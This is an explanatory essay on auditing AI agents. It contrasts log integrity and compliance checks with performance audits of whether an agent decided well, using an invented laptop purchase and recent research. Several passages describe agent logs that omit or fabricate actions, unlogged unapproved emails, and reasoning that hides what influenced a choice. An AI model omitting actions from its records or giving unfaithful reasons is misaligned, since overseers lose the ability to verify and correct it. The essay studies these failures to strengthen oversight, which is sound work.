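# Auditing whether an AI agent decided well, not only whether its records are sound

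## What does an audit of an AI agent check, and what can it miss?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, such as by buying things, sending messages, booking meetings or filing forms. An audit of an agent independently checks what the agent did against stated benchmarks. Most work on auditing agents so far concerns their records and the rules they operate under. An auditor can examine both thoroughly without assessing whether the agent chose well.

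### Agents, principals and counterparties

Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. For example, an agent with access to a purchasing system can order a laptop, while a chatbot without tools can only recommend one.

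The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a seller or the seller's own agent. These terms come from economics and law. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents negotiate for their users, compares AI agents to attorneys, estate agents and financial advisers, who all deal with outsiders whose interests differ from their principal's. These professionals owe their principals a duty of loyalty, which means putting the principal's interests ahead of all others, including their own. They also owe a duty of care, which means working with the competence and diligence normal for the job. The Microsoft researchers think AI agents should ultimately meet similar standards.

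Firms have begun to delegate purchases in this way. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes an update to Amazon's online store for business software. A company can now let an agent make purchases there, and the company itself sets the agent's budget and the rules for which purchases a person must approve. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon vice president who runs the store, said that customers who are comfortable with it should be able to let agents buy some categories of product "100% independently".

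In an invented example, a firm tells its agent to buy 20 laptops within a week, for at most $1,000 each, from suppliers on its approved list. The agent accepts the first quote it receives, $940 a machine. The log of the purchase is signed and complete, and the agent respected every limit. But another approved supplier offered an equivalent machine at $810, so the firm may have overpaid by $2,600, about 14% of its $18,800 bill. Agents behaved similarly in an earlier Microsoft simulation of a marketplace, taking the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

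### The parts of an audit

This purchase might need the kind of examination that auditors call an assurance engagement. The framework of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2021) lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report that carries the conclusion. National audit offices work with much the same elements, as INTOSAI, their international organisation, sets out in *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019).

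The parties to an audit are the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users. The responsible party answers for whatever the auditor examines. In the laptop case, the natural candidate is the head of purchasing, who put the agent to work. The agent itself hardly qualifies, because INTOSAI reserves the role for individuals and organisations. The intended users are the people who will rely on the report, here perhaps the firm's board, acting on behalf of the firm, which is the principal.

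Two of the three parties can belong to the same company. According to *The five elements*, a short guide from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, an auditor may give assurance over a client's own operations for the client's own use, as long as the people who run the operation are different from the people ultimately responsible for the organisation. The framework does not accept an engagement whose only intended user is the responsible party. If the head of purchasing commissioned a report on the agent that nobody else was meant to read, the engagement would fail that test.

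The subject matter is whatever the auditor examines, such as a single purchase or everything the agent bought in a quarter. It must be identifiable, and auditors must be able to evaluate it consistently, so that the result does not depend on who does the evaluating.

Criteria are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge the subject matter. INTOSAI and the IAASB both require criteria that suit the engagement, and ICAEW says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Readers of the report also need access to the criteria to understand what a favourable conclusion means. An auditor can use the $1,000 cap as it stands, but can't use "a sensible price" until someone defines it.

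Evidence is any information that helps the auditor decide whether the subject matter meets the criteria. For the laptops, it would include the agent's log, the invoice, a confirmation from the supplier and an interview with the head of purchasing. The auditor can also repeat a calculation or a whole procedure to see whether it gives the same result. There must be enough evidence to persuade a knowledgeable person, and it must be relevant and reliable.

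An auditor's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor states that the subject matter does or does not meet the criteria. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the criteria were not met. INTOSAI says that no audit gives absolute assurance. This applies to an audit of a 20-laptop purchase as well as an audit of a ministry's accounts.

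### Three questions about one purchase

An auditor with the laptop file on the desk could be trying to find out any of three things.

An auditor checks that nobody has altered the entries since they were written (record integrity) and that every event has an entry (completeness). An unaltered log may still lack an event that was never recorded, so auditors look for a second record that the agent does not write.

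*Did the agent keep to the rules?* This is the business of a compliance audit, which compares actions with stated rules, limits and permissions.

An audit of decision quality judges how good the agent's choice was for its principal, the firm, given the options and information available when the agent made it. The nearest established practice is the performance audit, in which government auditors ask whether an organization used its resources economically and efficiently and achieved its purposes.

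An auditor can clearly establish whether the record of the laptop purchase is sound and whether the purchase followed the rules. It did follow them, because the agent bought 20 machines within the week, under the cap, and from an approved supplier. The auditor can't establish as clearly whether the decision was good, and the published methods for auditing agents would not help.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from a company's agent that emails customer information to someone who should not have it. They want an auditor to be able to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They classify an action as "comply" or "violate", but the case is undecidable if the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. Establishing responsibility goes beyond checking records and rules, but it doesn't show whether the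 decision was good, because an auditor could trace a purchase through every person and program involved without learning whether it was a good buy.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends the method from single actions to the general claims that companies make, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can check such a claim only after someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor can then judge the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. An auditor can't check the claim "our agent is safe", because it names no policy.

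Suppose the firm claims that every laptop the agent bought that week met the purchasing policy then in force. The auditor collects the agent's log, the supplier's invoice, the warehouse's delivery record and the finance department's list of approved suppliers. The records agree and cover every purchase, so they support the claim. But the auditor could apply the method faultlessly without learning about the cheaper $810 laptop, because no rule told the agent to look for it and so none of the required records has to mention it. This is not a flaw in Zhao's method, which expressly judges only compliance with stated policies. The method can't check every written rule either. Zhao counts "discloses no identifying information" among the rules that logs of this kind cannot settle, because applying it means interpreting what the agent wrote.

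Assurance standards allow auditors to go further. The IAASB's framework accepts an organisation's performance or behaviour as a subject matter, and for behaviour it allows a statement of effectiveness as well as one of compliance. The difficulty is finding suitable criteria. If the available criteria don't suit the whole subject, the framework lets the auditor look for better ones or report only on the aspects that the existing criteria fit. With the laptops, an auditor might compare the price with what the approved suppliers were charging that week and leave aside whether the machines suited the staff. That report would be narrow, but it would at least take the $810 offer into account.

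A cheaper offer would not prove that the firm overpaid. The cheaper supplier may have been unable to deliver 20 machines by the deadline, or may have posted its offer the day after the agent bought. The firm may also have set the $1,000 cap because it would accept any price below that and wanted the job done quickly. A complete log of the agent's actions might include none of these facts, so an auditor would have to look for them elsewhere.

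Whether that is worth pursuing depends partly on its materiality. INTOSAI considers a matter material if knowing about it would be likely to influence the decisions of the report's users. A board may not care about $2,600, but it would probably care that the agent always takes the first quote, on every kind of purchase.

### Fewer instructions, less to comply with

If the firm had required three quotes, an ordinary compliance audit would have caught the agent, and for laptops such a rule may well be enough. But the rule only guards against a failure that somebody foresaw, and an agent can comply with it by collecting quotes from three expensive suppliers. A firm that adds another rule for each such gap ends up making the decisions itself in advance, leaving the agent to do little more than place orders.

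Checks on software vendors have the same problem. Adam Markowitz, the head of Drata, a company that automates compliance work, told Shao that one security review can test a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements. An agent can now run through them in minutes, quoting the passage in the vendor's documents that supports each finding. This is useful, and a human reviewer can verify it line by line. But a vendor could pass on every requirement and still be the wrong one to buy from.

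How much a compliance audit can cover depends on how much the principal wrote down. If the firm had named the model, the supplier and the price, the agent would have had little left to decide, and a compliance audit would have examined nearly all of its work. The actual instruction set four limits and left the agent free within them. If the firm had said only "get the new staff suitable laptops", the agent would have had almost no instructions to violate. It could have paid $600 a machine or $2,000, and bought within an hour or negotiated for a month, and a compliance audit would have passed any of these purchases. The less specific the instructions are, the easier it is to pass a compliance audit and the less the board learns from a pass.

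People seem to give AI agents more autonomy as they get used to them, at least in programming, where the evidence is best. Anthropic examined use of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users were still watching, and they interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns against 5% for newer users. But they had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This is partly because the more steps a task has, the harder it is for anyone to approve them one at a time.

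These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover only one company's products. Programmers can also often see when code doesn't work, so human oversight of purchasing may loosen differently. Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, another compliance company, told Shao that he expects agents to handle more small, high-volume purchases entirely on their own, but that deals of seven figures and up will always involve a person. An $18,800 laptop order is well below that threshold.

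Principals may not notice an agent's bad decisions, so an auditor may be needed even when nobody complains. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and no human signed off on any deal, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice. The firm with the laptops is in much the same position. It received 20 working machines on time, each $60 under the limit, and has no reason to think anything went wrong unless someone looks for the other quote.

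## How far can a perfect record take an auditor?

An auditor may be unable to judge an agent's choice even from a signed and complete log, like the one for the laptop purchase. The techniques that protect a log protect only its entries, which often omit much of the information relevant to a choice.

### How a log shows later edits

Most tamper-evident logs rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of characters called its hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash, so a hash identifies its data like a fingerprint.

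In a hash-chained log, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and eₙ is what the agent records at step n, the hash at that step is hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁). Suppose an agent books a hotel room and writes three entries: a search, the choice of a room at $240 a night, and the booking. Later changing $240 to $140 would change the second entry's hash, so it would no longer match the copy in the third. An auditor can detect the edit by recalculating every hash from the start. Deleting the second entry would break the chain in the same place.

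A forger could also recalculate all the later hashes so that the chain looks intact. Digital signatures make this harder. The log's owner signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. An outsider without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered entry, but the owner can still rewrite the log and sign it again. To rule that out, an auditor needs a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint, that someone else has held since the agent wrote the entries, because a rewritten chain won't reproduce that hash.

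All of these checks compare the log with an earlier state of the same log. If the agent opened the page of a cheaper hotel and the software never wrote an entry for it, the entries on either side follow one another directly, so the hashes and the checkpoint still match and the signatures still verify.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The top level adds little delay. Their tool, which checks each action before the agent takes it and then signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action. Firms therefore have little excuse for an unprotected log, but an omission is invisible at all four levels.

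In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness (the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log) falsify its own hash-chained log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified on all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the harness exposed every fault. Even when run exactly as released, one widely used harness dropped some of the model's requested actions from its records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

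### A claim about outgoing emails

Zhao builds this problem into the method for checking companies' claims about their agents. The method fixes the policy, scope, records and decision rule in advance. The worked example involves an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says a person approves every external email. Zhao rewrites this as a claim an auditor can check: in March 2026, every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment met version 3 of policy P-7.

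P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash. Three records are relevant to the claim: the log the agent writes, the authorization server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of every email that leaves the firm. The rewritten claim is narrower than the public one because it covers only emails with attachments and allows a person to approve a batch of documents at once.

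One genuine email that broke the policy is enough for a verdict of "contradicted". If the email broke the policy because it had no grant, the log that should contain the grant must also be complete for the relevant period. "Supported" requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied. In all other cases the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

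The auditor starts with only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and puts no limit on whom the agent can email. The configuration shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March, so the claim is undecidable.

For one email, the agent's log lists a permission grant. The server recorded a person approving that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. That email complied, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to an approval before supporting the claim.

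Another email went to a press address. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server's log contains no grant. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The confirmation doesn't change that, because it only shows that the agent's own interface recorded an event.

No surviving record shows a grant for a third email, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The person may have approved the email properly, so the auditor can't call it a violation. The verdict is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

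In the last problem, the agent's log is signed and chained and verifies perfectly, but it contains three emails where the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot decide this case either without another record that identifies the sender.

Zhao proves that an auditor who has only the agent's log can't always tell whether a claim about the agent is true. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose the claim is that the agent sent only approved emails. In one possible history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so a rule that sees only the log gives the same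 verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

An auditor needs to meet three conditions to support a claim of this kind. First, the auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, which usually means a record that the audited party doesn't write, such as the gateway's. Second, independent records must tie each approval to the details that determine what the action does, here the recipient and the attachment. This is a practical problem too, because a current draft from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, leaves such details out of its minimum list of audit fields. Third, the auditor must check completeness separately from integrity, because leaving an email out of the records changes none of the signatures or hashes.

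The proofs assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. The first assumption is optimistic, because Dai and colleagues easily made a harness fabricate an entry. If agents' logs can contain invented actions, an auditor should also want outside confirmation of a logged action before using it to contradict a claim. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real agent's records.

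### What laws and guidance ask of a log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as machinery. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that books hotels. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records settle a given claim or who should write them. A firm could therefore comply and still have only a log that its own agent wrote.

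Nian and colleagues ask for more. They list five properties that an agent's records need before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

- *Action recoverability* means that an auditor can work out what the agent did. A log that notes a database query but omits its terms and results fails here.
- *Lifecycle coverage* means that the record includes the context of each action. An email looks different if a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent then reworded it.
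- *Policy checkability* means that the record has every field needed to apply the rules.
- *Responsibility attribution* means that an auditor can trace an action back through tools and other agents to whoever started it.
- *Evidence integrity* means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

None of the approaches they reviewed covers all five, and they have not yet fully audited any system.

Researchers, AI developers and regulators increasingly agree that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. Some guidance extends this to the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it found influenced its decision. An auditor of decisions would want these details, but firms that log only what compliance requires have little reason to keep them.

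### The records that a decision audit needs

According to Zhao, even a compliance audit cannot establish what an approver understood or whether an agent followed rules that depend on the meaning of a text. A grant shows that someone using a particular account approved an email, but not whether that person read the attachment or understood the consequences.

Judging whether an agent decided well is even harder. Nian and colleagues observe that an agent's log typically records what each step did but not what it relied on. To judge the hotel booking, an auditor would need at least four kinds of record that ordinary logs tend to omit.

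| Record | What it would contain for a hotel booking | Who could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Options the agent saw and did not take | The search results in the order the agent received them, and the pages it opened | The operator of the search tool or booking site |
| Information available at the time | Dated prices, vacancies and cancellation terms, including any the agent never looked up | The booking site or a price archive |
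| The principal's known preferences | Instructions, travel policy, past bookings and corrections, as they stood before the search | The principal |
| The provider's commercial interests | Commissions, paid rankings and any instruction to favour partner hotels | The company that provides the agent |

The rejected options matter because an agent can make a bad booking either by searching badly and missing the better hotel, or by finding it and passing it over. The final booking looks the same in both cases, but the remedy is different.

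The auditor also needs to know what information the agent had. Prices change within hours, so looking up the hotel a month later won't show what the agent saw. Even the text that the agent read can be difficult to reconstruct. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and note that the inputs can come from the task, the software around the model, and the model's provider. A log of everything the agent read still wouldn't show what else it could easily have found, so the auditor needs an outside source for that.

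Records of preferences need dates too. A traveller who slept badly may sincerely remember asking for a quiet room, whether or not they did. If the principal's instructions and standing preferences were recorded before the search, the auditor doesn't have to rely on that memory.

The provider's commercial interests may leave no trace in the log. A company that earns commission from some hotels could tell its agent to favour them through a system prompt, the standing instructions that users usually don't see. It could also build the preference into the ranking of the search results, so that the agent might choose sensibly from a skewed list. Disclosing commissions would help the auditor decide which bookings to examine, though it wouldn't prove that a commission influenced any of them.

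These records would contain much more about the principal's habits and plans than a list of completed bookings does. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary audit records can conflict with privacy rules that limit how much data firms may keep.

Richer records can change a verdict substantially. Kirgis and colleagues studied the results of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. An agent's score was the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts. The researchers looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which the more capable agents did worse. AI judges then read the full instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the official answer, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, including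 nine in which the official answer was inconsistent with the policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The logs also exposed weaknesses that the scores had hidden. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues consider log analysis necessary for credible evaluation but don't claim that it is sufficient. They also had an advantage that an auditor of real hotel bookings would lack, because each task came with a written policy and an official answer, however flawed.

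### Can an auditor rely on the agent's stated reasons?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a log that includes it may seem to explain why the agent chose one hotel over another. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the choice. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), a paper on checking agents' reasoning, warns that agents' plans and their stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that didn't determine what happened.

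How much an auditor can learn depends on which text the log keeps. Reasoning models produce "thinking" text before their final answer, and the two can differ. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 such models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as the opinion of a supposed professor or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. The model mentioned the hint in both texts in 32.4% of these cases, only in its thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor with only the final answers would have seen no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time. The share of cases with the hint mentioned only in the thinking ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

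Models may also disclose some influences more readily than others. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of reasoning models, cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If shopping agents behave similarly, an auditor can't assume that an agent influenced by a sponsored ranking would mention it.

Young detected acknowledgements by searching for keywords, but a model can mention a professor without being swayed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such word checks can mislead, and that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Leaving out the hint is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the reasoning is false, though it still leaves the auditor unaware of something that affected the choice.

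Poker allows a more direct test, because a program can calculate a reasonable move for each hand. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had AI agents play Texas Hold'em and checked separately whether each agent's action matched its stated decision and whether that decision followed from its stated reasoning. The actions almost always matched the stated decisions, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. These low rates depended on having the agents state their decision on a separate line. When a program tried to extract the decision from ordinary prose, it reported mismatches of 22% to 26% for the two models where this was possible, mostly because it misread the text.

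The reasoning was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could analyse were of this kind, compared with 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Nearly all of Haiku's erred towards caution. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

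An auditor can look for contradictions like this without knowing the best move. Keeping the agent's estimates, rule and decision in separate log fields helps. Asking the model to review its own reasoning is a cruder check. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its answers where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the other 56.

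The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

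(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, that is 30% of the possible gain. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own workings that outsiders lack.

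But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation would look sensible in a log, and only the second case shows that something other than the stated principle affected the choice.

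These results make stated reasons more useful as evidence about a pattern of decisions than about a single one. An auditor could use an agent's explanations to predict how it generally handles cancellation terms, then check the prediction against other bookings. The explanations are weaker evidence of why it booked one particular room. Asking the agent afterwards may not establish that either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, cautions against treating the output of a single run as definitive, because models don't always respond the same way. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse.

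Reasons for rejecting an option are easier to test, because they often refer to facts. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between candidates, such as films, from short profiles. In a pilot, the models stated what a rejected candidate lacked on only 20.8% of items when unprompted, but on 72.5% when asked. A log of unprompted reasoning may therefore contain few reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

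Rastogi then tested whether the reasons mattered by adding the supposedly missing fact to the rejected profile and asking again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The result did not hold up with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four. Larger models may do better. But about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. Rastogi could check this because he had the profiles, but an auditor who reads that an agent rejected a hotel for its lack of free cancellation can check it only if someone kept a copy of the hotel's page.

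## What does a performance audit do that a compliance audit does not?

An auditor with a copy of every page the agent read would still need a standard for judging the agent's choice. Government auditors have the same problem when a ministry has followed every rule but may have wasted money. They use performance audits to assess how well an organisation used its resources and whether it achieved its aims.

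IDI, an offshoot of INTOSAI, helps national audit offices apply INTOSAI's standards. Its *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026) illustrates the difference with a ministry that buys official vehicles. A compliance auditor would check whether staff followed the procurement procedures. A performance auditor might check that too, and would also ask how often the vehicles sit unused, whether the ministry paid a fair price, whether private businesses buy them more cheaply, and whether hiring vehicles when needed would cost less. The ministry could follow its procedures perfectly and still do badly on all four questions.

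Performance auditing developed in the late 1960s, led by what is now the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's main auditor. Federal programmes and spending had grown quickly in the mid-1960s. According to Becker's *A Guide to the GAO Yellow Book*, the head of the office responded in 1972 by publishing the first edition of its auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

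Performance auditing spread to Canada, Israel and most American states, and INTOSAI endorsed its first standards for it in 2001. Nearly every national audit office, or supreme audit institution (SAI), now has a mandate to do performance audits as well as financial and compliance audits, according to IDI's *SAIs are responsive to emerging issues, but struggle to strategically engage*.

### Economy, efficiency and effectiveness

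The main international standard is INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019), or ISSAI 3000. It requires the objective of every performance audit to relate to one or more of economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The accompanying guidance, INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019), defines these "three Es". Each leads to a different question about the laptops in the earlier example, which the agent bought for $940 each while another approved supplier was offering an equivalent machine for $810.

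- *Economy* means minimising the cost of resources while still getting the right quantity and quality on time. Could the firm have bought 20 equivalent laptops within the week for less than $940 each?
- *Efficiency* means getting the most output from the available resources. Does the agent need less staff time and computing to complete an order like this than the purchasing staff did?
- *Effectiveness* means meeting objectives and achieving the intended results. Did the new staff have laptops that let them do their jobs when they started?

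Efficiency is relative, so an auditor can only judge it by comparison, for example with another organisation, an earlier period, or an accepted list of what efficient organisations do. Here the auditor could use the last 50 laptop orders that people placed for comparison.

To judge effectiveness, auditors check whether the organisation met its objectives and whether the programme under audit was the reason. New staff might be productive because the agent chose their laptops well, or because the IT department upgraded poor ones. The most rigorous way to separate such causes is to compare results with those of a control group that the programme didn't affect, but governments often can't arrange one. Auditors may instead set out the assumptions that link spending to results, which evaluators call a theory of change, and check each one. For the laptops, the assumptions might be that they arrive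 before the staff do, that they run the firm's software, and that staff would otherwise have had nothing to work on.

A purchase can do well on one of the three Es and badly on another. A $600 laptop that can't run the firm's software is economical but ineffective. INTOSAI therefore advises auditors not to look at any of the three in complete isolation, even though a single audit often concentrates on one.

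### Starting from results, problems or systems

ISSAI 3000 requires auditors to choose a result-oriented, problem-oriented or system-oriented approach, or to combine them. The best choice depends largely on how clearly the aims are stated.

A result-oriented audit compares what happened with what was supposed to happen. This is easiest when a law or strategy clearly states the desired outcome. If the firm had told its agent to find the cheapest laptop that met a certain specification, the auditor could check whether the agent did.

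A problem-oriented audit starts from something that has apparently gone wrong and looks for the causes. It needs broad agreement that there is a problem, but not a clear statement of aims. Suppose the firm's average spending per laptop rose by 15% in the quarter after the agent took over. The auditor would first confirm the rise, then investigate whether it came from the agent's choices, higher market prices or staff who needed better machines.

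A system-oriented audit examines how an organisation manages an activity, including whether it has a sound plan, monitors the results, and changes the plan when the results are poor. INTOSAI notes that this approach can work even when nobody has stated the aims clearly or agreed that there is a problem, because basic principles of good management still apply. The laptop firm is in this position because it gave its agent four limits but no broader aim, and nobody has complained. An auditor could still ask whether anyone reviews purchases below the price cap, or would notice if the agent always bought from the same supplier.

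### Criteria when the rules don't settle the matter

Compliance auditors can usually take their criteria from laws, policies and contracts. According to INTOSAI, performance auditors typically don't have such clear criteria. IDI warns that an organisation's goals may be vague, contradictory or missing, and that its internal standards may be too weak to indicate good performance. The firm's $1,000 cap is a weak standard in this sense, because the agent could stay within it on every order and still overpay every time.

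Performance auditors therefore also draw criteria from other sources, such as good practice, expert opinion, earlier results or comparable organisations. INTOSAI allows criteria to describe what should happen under laws, regulations or objectives, what good practice would lead one to expect, or what could happen under better conditions. For the laptops, these might be the $1,000 cap, the price similar firms paid that week, and the $810 offer. The purchase meets the first criterion, may meet the second and fails the third. The choice of criteria can therefore decide the verdict before the auditor examines any evidence.

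INTOSAI requires audit criteria to have five qualities so that the choice of criteria is not arbitrary. An auditor might propose the criterion that "the agent should pay the lowest available price".

- *Relevant* criteria help answer the audit questions and help the report's users make decisions. This one is relevant if the board is deciding whether to let the agent keep buying.
- *Complete* criteria leave out no important factor. This one ignores quality and delivery time.
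- *Understandable* criteria are clear and not open to widely different interpretations. Here, "available" could mean available from approved suppliers or from anyone online.
- *Reliable* criteria lead another auditor to a reasonably consistent conclusion in the same circumstances. With this one, two auditors who searched different price lists could disagree.
- *Objective* criteria are free from bias on the part of the auditor or the audited body. If the auditor wrote this one after finding the $810 offer, the head of purchasing might suspect that its purpose was to produce a bad verdict.

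IDI adds that criteria should be testable, meaning that the auditor can work out what evidence would show whether the organisation met them.

A better criterion might be: "On orders above $5,000, the agent should get a price for an equivalent machine from every approved supplier that can deliver on time, and pay at most 5% more than the lowest." This covers quality and timing, and two auditors would probably apply it the same way. But the 5% limit is still a judgement. The agent paid 16% more than the lowest price, so it would fail with a limit of 5% or 10% but pass with a limit of 20%.

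The firm never gave its agent this standard, so the head of purchasing may consider it unfair. ISSAI 3000 requires auditors to discuss their criteria with the audited body during planning or fieldwork, partly so that both sides understand them the same way. The audited body may also know something the auditor doesn't, for example that the cheaper supplier delivered its last two orders late. The auditor still makes the final choice. If the two sides can't agree, IDI suggests consulting outside experts. The auditor may then keep the disputed criteria and explain why in the report.

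Under ISSAI 3000, a performance audit examines whether the government prepared and carried out decisions efficiently and effectively, without questioning the legislature's intentions, though the exact limit depends on each audit office's mandate. Auditors can still examine whether decision-makers had adequate information, and a problem-oriented audit can propose changing a law that causes severe, verified problems.

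In the laptop case, the board's role resembles the legislature's. The auditor would accept the board's decision to hire 20 people and give them laptops, but could report that the one-week deadline ruled out cheaper suppliers. It is harder to say how far an auditor should defer to a principal's many smaller choices, and competent auditors may disagree.

### The four elements of a finding

IDI describes four elements of a full audit finding: the criteria (what should be), the condition (what the auditor found), the cause of any gap between the two, and the effect of that gap.

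In IDI's example, the criterion is a World Health Organization figure of 0.43 psychiatric hospital beds per thousand inhabitants. The condition is that a country averages only 0.37, with 0.53 in one region and 0.04 in another. The cause is that the country has no state or municipal mental health plans and so did not consider how it was distributing beds among regions. The effects are that service is poor where beds are scarce and that patients move elsewhere for care.

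If the auditor has confirmed that the cheaper offer was open when the agent bought the laptops and that the supplier could have met the deadline, a finding might read as follows.

- *Criteria:* On orders above $5,000, the agent should get a price from every approved supplier that can deliver an equivalent machine on time, and pay at most 5% more than the lowest.
- *Condition:* The agent accepted the first quote, $940 a machine, without contacting another approved supplier that was offering an equivalent laptop at $810.
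- *Cause:* The firm told the agent to stay under $1,000 but not to compare prices, and nobody reviewed purchases below that limit.
- *Effect:* The firm paid $2,600 more than necessary, and will probably overpay on similar orders until it changes its instructions or its reviews.

The cause is usually the hardest element to establish. IDI advises auditors to keep asking "why?" until they reach the thing that most needs fixing. If the auditor reports only that the agent took the first quote, the board won't know what to change. Even the cause given above may be wrong. This agent may tend to accept first offers even when told to compare prices, in which case new instructions would achieve little. The auditor would have to test this before recommending new instructions.

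A lack of information can also be a finding. If nobody kept the other suppliers' prices, the auditor may be unable to say whether the firm overpaid, but can report that the firm cannot tell whether its agent buys well. INTOSAI counts the absence of reliable information as a possible reason to audit a topic.

The main differences between the two kinds of audit are as follows.

| | Compliance audit | Performance audit |
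|---|---|---|
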